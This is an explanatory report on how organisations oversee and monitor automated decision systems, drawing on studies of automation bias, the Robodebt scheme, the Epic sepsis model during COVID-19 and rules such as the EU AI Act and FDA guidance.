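The agency can't simply copy the successful condition. In the simulator, failures occurred within a half-hour session, whereas the agency's officer may wait weeks for one. Sterz and colleagues observe that a normal person's mind will wander if the work is uneventful enough. A more realistic arrangement is to give the officer other work that can wait and let an alarm interrupt it.

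Telling people to be careful has mixed results. Kupfer and colleagues varied the instructions they gave participants as well as the data display. Participants told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those given only general information, but participants told that they were responsible for the decision did not. In earlier flight simulations, responsibility did reduce uncritical acceptance, so its effect may depend on the task or on how people learn that they are responsible. Kupfer and colleagues also cite studies in which people who had experienced a system's errors during training later relied on it less. In another flight simulation, two-person crews were as prone to uncritical acceptance as individuals. Practice with real examples of failure therefore looks more promising than adding a second reviewer.

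People can also check too much. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with four groups of three people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results. One of them complained, "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything". Participants reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless.

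After discussing the task, the participants preferred to focus on a few answers, such as those with full or zero points and those where an error would make a student fail. They wanted to know what their role was, where the AI was weak, and whether their work made a difference. They also wanted contact with other overseers. Two groups left the accept and reject buttons out of their designs so that users would not feel they had to judge every answer.

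The study had only twelve participants, aged 20 to 32, and collected experiences and ideas without testing whether the new designs helped anyone find more errors. But the agency's caseworkers could easily fall into the same habit. If they receive 160 held refusals with the instruction to "check the data", they will probably reassess every case from the beginning. A better list would start with the households whose payslips differ from the register and state that only the income needs checking.

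### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Critics object that a duty of oversight can make matters worse. An agency can defend a poor system by pointing to the official who oversees it, then blame that official when the system fails. Ben Green, whose work Sterz and colleagues discuss, analysed 41 policy documents and argued that people often can't do what such policies expect of them. Organisations often introduce a system because human judgment is flawed, then appoint the same humans to correct the system. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of control" in which overseers become scapegoats for the decisions of designers and managers.

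In the interviews with engineers, one said that they tracked shifts in the data sometimes for self-protection. If performance dropped, the records would help to explain why, but they would probably not have prevented the drop.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. Human operators have caught errors by automated systems, and research has identified conditions that help them do so. In one example, which resembles the agency's design, a model produces a prediction set and a person chooses from it whenever it contains more than one answer. On certain tasks, people decided more accurately when they could choose only from the set. This supports having people decide uncertain cases, but it doesn't show that a duty officer will respond well to a rare alarm.

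Their account of responsibility is also a reply to the charge of scapegoating. An overseer who has causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and one who also has the right intentions is effective. By the same reasoning, an officer who couldn't know about a fault or couldn't stop the system was never an effective overseer and doesn't deserve the blame. *Don't blame me* (2026) found a similar pattern in how people see themselves. In its study of a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. But how responsible people feel doesn't determine whom an employer disciplines. The officer is better protected by a log of when the alarm arrived, what it contained, who had the authority to stop the system and whether anyone overruled the officer.

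The objection is strongest where people accept an overseer's presence in place of evidence that the overseer can prevent harm. Green would require that evidence before anyone relies on human oversight. The agency can collect some of it by planting faults at unannounced times and recording whether officers hold the affected refusals before the letters go out. Ten successes in ten drills would show, with 95% confidence, only that officers succeed at least 74% of the time. A few failures would be informative much sooner. If officers regularly miss the deadline, the agency must automate the hold, change the officers' working conditions or stop using the system for refusals.

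## How well is monitoring done in practice, and what does the law require?

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, which ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019. It is unusually well documented because the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it in 2017, a class action over it was settled in the Federal Court in 2021, and a Royal Commission reported on it in 2023.

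A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers had reported, usually for a whole year. The software compared those totals with what the person had declared. If they differed and the person didn't supply payslips, it spread the total evenly over the period:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 (simpler than the real rules). Someone works for half the year at $2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other half:

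| | True income per fortnight | Averaged income | Benefit due on true income | Benefit due on averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 | not claimed |
| 13 fortnights out of work | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $50 |

The person correctly received 13 × $500 = $6,500. The software calculates that only $650 was due and bills the person for the $5,850 difference. Averaging is harmless for someone with a steady wage, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

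Before the scheme, officials checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand. By the end of 2016, the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

### The warnings about Robodebt

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advise that averaging does not fit the law | The proposal goes to Cabinet with the statement that no new law is needed |
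| From late 2016 | Complaints multiply, and about a fifth of those who receive letters turn out to owe nothing | The government presents this as the system working as intended |
| From March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | The department neither appeals nor stops averaging |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman reports that the department never modelled how many debts would be too high | The department improves its letters and website |
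| August 2018 | A private law firm drafts advice that averaging is unlawful | The department leaves the advice in draft |
| November 2019 | The government concedes a test case in the Federal Court | The government stops relying on averaging alone |

People at every level had information that should have stopped the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet allowed Cabinet to be misled, and that the head of the department running the scheme did nothing of substance when she learned of the legal problem. It also found that officials misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The tribunal rulings had little effect outside the individual cases, partly because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level and the department didn't file an appeal that would have brought the question before a court.

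The failed assumption was that people earn their income evenly over the year. Most of the monitors described so far would have missed this. The tax data were largely accurate and complete. Drift monitoring assumes that the reference data are sound, but the method was wrong from the first day, so comparing one year's data with the next would have shown no shift.

A random audit would have revealed the fault quickly. If a fifth of the debts were baseless, collecting the payslips for 20 debts chosen at random would have had a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of exposing at least one baseless debt. The audit would have had to include people who never replied to the letters, because the department otherwise mainly learned the true fortnightly incomes of people who objected, and many paid without objecting.

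An invariant that blocked any debt without evidence of income for each fortnight concerned would have been more effective still. Software can enforce that rule, just as it can hold a refusal until a caseworker has reviewed it, but someone has to choose to impose it. After the legal advice of 2014, the department no longer lacked information, and a better dashboard would have given the same officials one more warning to set aside. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider giving an independent body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

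### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

The second case began with a real change in the population. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from data such as temperature, pulse and laboratory results. When the estimate exceeds a limit the hospital has chosen, the software alerts staff.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted these alerts at 24 US hospitals in four health systems before and during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. The number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients after postponing planned operations. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

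The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. Published accounts by staff and researchers, including Finlayson and colleagues (2021) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, attribute the decision to excessive alerts. Nurses felt the extra load directly, so the people receiving the alerts noticed the problem before any statistical test detected it. The hospital already had a clinical AI committee with the authority to act.

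The assumption that current patients resembled those used to build the model failed in two ways at once. The inputs changed because there were no longer patients recovering from planned surgery, which left a sicker population. The meaning of the inputs also changed, because fever now often meant COVID-19 instead of a bacterial infection.

A simple monitor of the model's outputs could have shown the change. In a hospital with 500 patients, a 9% share has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points from chance alone, so a jump to 21% is more than nine standard deviations. Even a Shewhart control chart, using only a daily count that the hospital already had, would have raised an alarm well before the share reached 21%.

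The count could not have shown whether the alerts were wrong, because patients with severe COVID-19 were in danger and some had sepsis. To measure the model's accuracy, the hospital would have needed diagnoses. These arrive later, and treatment prompted by the alerts can change them. The published figures also do not show whether switching the model off helped or harmed patients.

The model was already performing poorly before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the same Michigan hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. It scored 0.63 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. A drift monitor calibrated on 2019 data would have treated this weak performance as normal, so the hospital needed to test the model against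 its own patients' true diagnoses before setting up a monitor.

It's also unclear who should have been monitoring the Epic model. The vendor could compare many hospitals but did not treat the patients, while each hospital saw only its own alerts. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) describes the model as one of several cases of an "accountability vacuum", in which responsibility for validating, monitoring and correcting a clinical system is unclear or exists only on paper.

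### A change that a monitor did catch

The record consists mostly of failures, because successful monitoring seldom leads to a public inquiry. In one well-documented success, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues ran daily checks and found that an endpoint at Together AI had switched to a different, larger language model.

The monitor directly tested the assumption that failed, which was that a fixed name refers to a fixed model. If the rent-assistance agency had been using this endpoint to read payslips, a daily check could have prompted it to stop and retest instead of relying on the new model for weeks.

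The monitor's success was limited. The provider had announced the change, so a customer who read its changelog would have known about it, and the larger model may have been better. The problem was also easier than the other two, because the monitor had a clear condition that it could check directly, whereas nobody at the Australian department was testing the assumption that earnings were even.

### How common is monitoring?

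The most quoted figure is that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment. Dolin and colleagues cite a review for it. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) examined public FDA documents for 692 devices and describe their own 9% more narrowly, as the share with a prospective study for post-market surveillance. A manufacturer may have a plan that the public summary leaves out, so the 9% covers only what outsiders can verify and may understate how many companies plan for surveillance.

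Evidence about patient outcomes is scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Without a baseline for patient outcomes, a hospital can check whether a device still performs as it did at first, but not whether it still benefits patients.

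Some AI-enabled medical devices are found to have faults after authorisation. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 authorised devices, of which 60 had a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls cover only the faults that somebody noticed, so a device may have no recalls simply because nobody monitors it.

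Hospitals are inconsistent in checking the AI they use. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of US hospitals used FDA-cleared AI for medical images in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Nong and colleagues (2025) found in a national survey that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. These shares are probably upper limits for continuous monitoring, because some hospitals may have evaluated their models only once.

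*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all of the studies had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The title overstates this evidence, because 12 studies are few and a research article may end its account at the launch even if the hospital's oversight continues. Still, the result suggests that researchers don't think they need to report such oversight.

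ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The share who were unsure is perhaps the most important result, because knowing about such errors is part of these people's jobs.

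Outside medicine, comparable figures are rare. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of 118 financial firms used AI. 34% said they fully understood the AI they used, and 46% said they understood it partly. A firm can hardly write down the assumptions of a model it only partly understands, though the survey didn't measure monitoring itself. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by government bodies, and six failed its basic requirements. It chose the nine partly for their impact on citizens, so they aren't a representative sample of Dutch government algorithms.

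Even an organisation that wants to monitor has few established examples to follow. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on particular methods as sparse and heterogeneous. Dolin and colleagues call current clinical practice manual, sporadic and reactive, and add that much harm may have occurred by the time clinicians detect a decline in performance.

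### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so the rent-assistance agency's model would be high-risk in the EU. The Act gives duties to the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and to the deployer, who uses it, so an agency that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

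The provider must design the system to automatically log events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring its operation. The provider must also enable human overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system. Under the Act, overseers should also remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's outputs.

After the sale, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring by actively collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check whether it still complies. The provider must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them.

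The deployer's duties are closer to the checks in the rent example:

- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Ensure that input data under the deployer's control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
- Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it may present a risk.
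- Keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months.

The second duty comes close to requiring a check of the population, but the Act sets no test, window, tolerance or maximum detection delay. An agency could argue that it complies whether it compares its applicants with the reference data every week or once a year. Much therefore depends on whether the provider's instructions give the deployer something definite to monitor, such as the condition that the 90% guarantee requires applicants to resemble last year's, or only a general direction to "monitor performance regularly".

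Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were originally due to apply to high-risk uses such as benefits and credit on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Parliament and the member states agreed on in May 2026, moves that date to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products under other EU safety laws, including many medical devices, the date moves to August 2, 2028.

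Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An agency that refuses a household because of an income figure that is months old may breach this requirement, whether or not it used a learned model.

### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA reviews evidence on most AI medical devices before they go on sale in the US. After that, the main general duty is to report harm. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties.

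Incident reports are better for detecting a broken pump than a drifting model. If a model's detection rate falls from 90% to 80%, each additional missed patient looks like an ordinary miss, and only a count over many patients reveals the decline. According to 24x7, a trade magazine, the American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to update its reporting system to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms.

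The FDA has been moving towards performance monitoring, but mostly through questions and drafts. Its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime discusses plans for monitoring performance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finishing this guidance a priority for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will only make recommendations, because FDA guidance does not bind companies as a regulation does.

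In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment. The agency said the request set no new expectations (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). In August 2026, it issued a discussion paper on devices with generative AI, again asking for views on monitoring after the sale (FDA, 2026).

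The FDA has also begun to pay for monitoring. ECRI (2026) announced on December 3 that the agency had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work in November, when he was looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for measuring the devices' performance over time in clinical use (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management, 2026). He gave no timetable, value or hospital names. ECRI has separately expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI.

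Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that ECRI will recruit an advisory group of hospitals until March 2027 and that 12 months of data will feed public dashboards. Yesil also calls the project a nationwide, real-time surveillance system. Schabacker more modestly describes a framework still in development, and the hospitals that will supply the data have yet to join. The contract does not change manufacturers' legal duties.

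Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before buying a device, how staff will detect a failure and who has the authority to take the device offline. Michigan could switch off its sepsis alerts within weeks because it had decided in advance who had that authority. Schabacker also doubts that requiring a clinician to look at each image offers much protection, because knowing that a clinician looked doesn't show how often reviewers catch serious errors.

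The Epic sepsis model falls largely outside this system, because hospitals used it without FDA clearance as part of their health-record software. A separate federal programme certifies such software. Since 2025 its rules have required developers to give users specified information about predictive tools, including how they monitor the tools' validity over time. ECRI's *AI Resources* describes a proposed federal rule, HTI-5, that would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on clinical decision support. If adopted, the rule could make that information harder to get.

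### Medical devices in the United Kingdom

Great Britain's rules on monitoring medical devices after sale became stricter on June 16, 2025. Every manufacturer, including those that make medical software, must have a surveillance plan and collect data on safety and performance while the device is in use. The deadline for reporting a serious incident fell from 30 days to 15 in most cases.

Manufacturers must also report when less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe than expected, even if no single incident would have to be reported. Trend reporting resembles a control chart and suits a gradually failing model better than case-by-case reports do. But it includes only incidents that someone has recognised, so a decline that nobody notices will not appear in the trend.

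Harvey (2026) observes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 shifting oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use. Harvey expects patients and developers to benefit only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring. Otherwise, a model can perform worse at a new hospital, where the data and patients are different, without anyone noticing for months.

### Banks and government agencies

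US bank supervisors were asking for checks on assumptions by 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk. They told banks to monitor whether changes in products, clients or market conditions meant a model should be adjusted or replaced, to compare predictions with actual outcomes, and to check that models were not used beyond their intended scope. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced the guidance with a shorter version. They still expect banks to monitor their models, but the new version does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

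The guidance is the closest of these official texts to the idea of an assumption monitor, and it helps explain why banks routinely compute the population stability index. It is not binding and leaves the choice of method to the bank, so it doesn't rule out the customary limit of 0.25, even for lenders too small to use it reliably.

A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to continually monitor "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that largely determine access to government benefits. Agencies must look for changes in each system, its context and its data. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although they can grant waivers. The memorandum does not cover states or cities.

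Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to validate that the data a system uses are relevant, accurate and up to date. Of the rules discussed here, this is the closest to an explicit requirement for a freshness check. Departments must also monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) imposes no duties, but its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring a system's behaviour in production and planning how to override or retire it. The 2026 report by Rao, Keller and colleagues discusses the difficulties of doing so and identifies open problems, but it does not set a standard that an auditor could use to pass or fail an agency.

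| | Checks on data, population or performance | Records and incident reports | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Representative inputs; performance over the system's lifetime | Logs; serious incidents | Main duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| FDA rules for cleared devices | No general duty to test for drift | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | Binding |
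| British device rules | Safety and performance data under a surveillance plan | Serious incidents and trends | Binding |
| US bank guidance | Changed conditions; predictions against outcomes | Documentation of models and their limits | Guidance |
| US federal memorandum | Changes in the system, context and data | Public inventory of AI uses | Binding on federal agencies |
| Canadian directive | Current and accurate data; scheduled review of outcomes | Published impact assessment | Binding on federal departments |
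| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended | Voluntary |

A law's definition of the systems it covers can matter more than its monitoring duties. The EU Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing annual income by 26 to get a fortnightly figure. A European Robodebt could therefore fall outside all of the Act's monitoring duties, although data protection and administrative law would still apply. The Canadian directive does cover such software, and a department that followed it would have had to ask whether a yearly average accurately reflected a person's income in a given fortnight.
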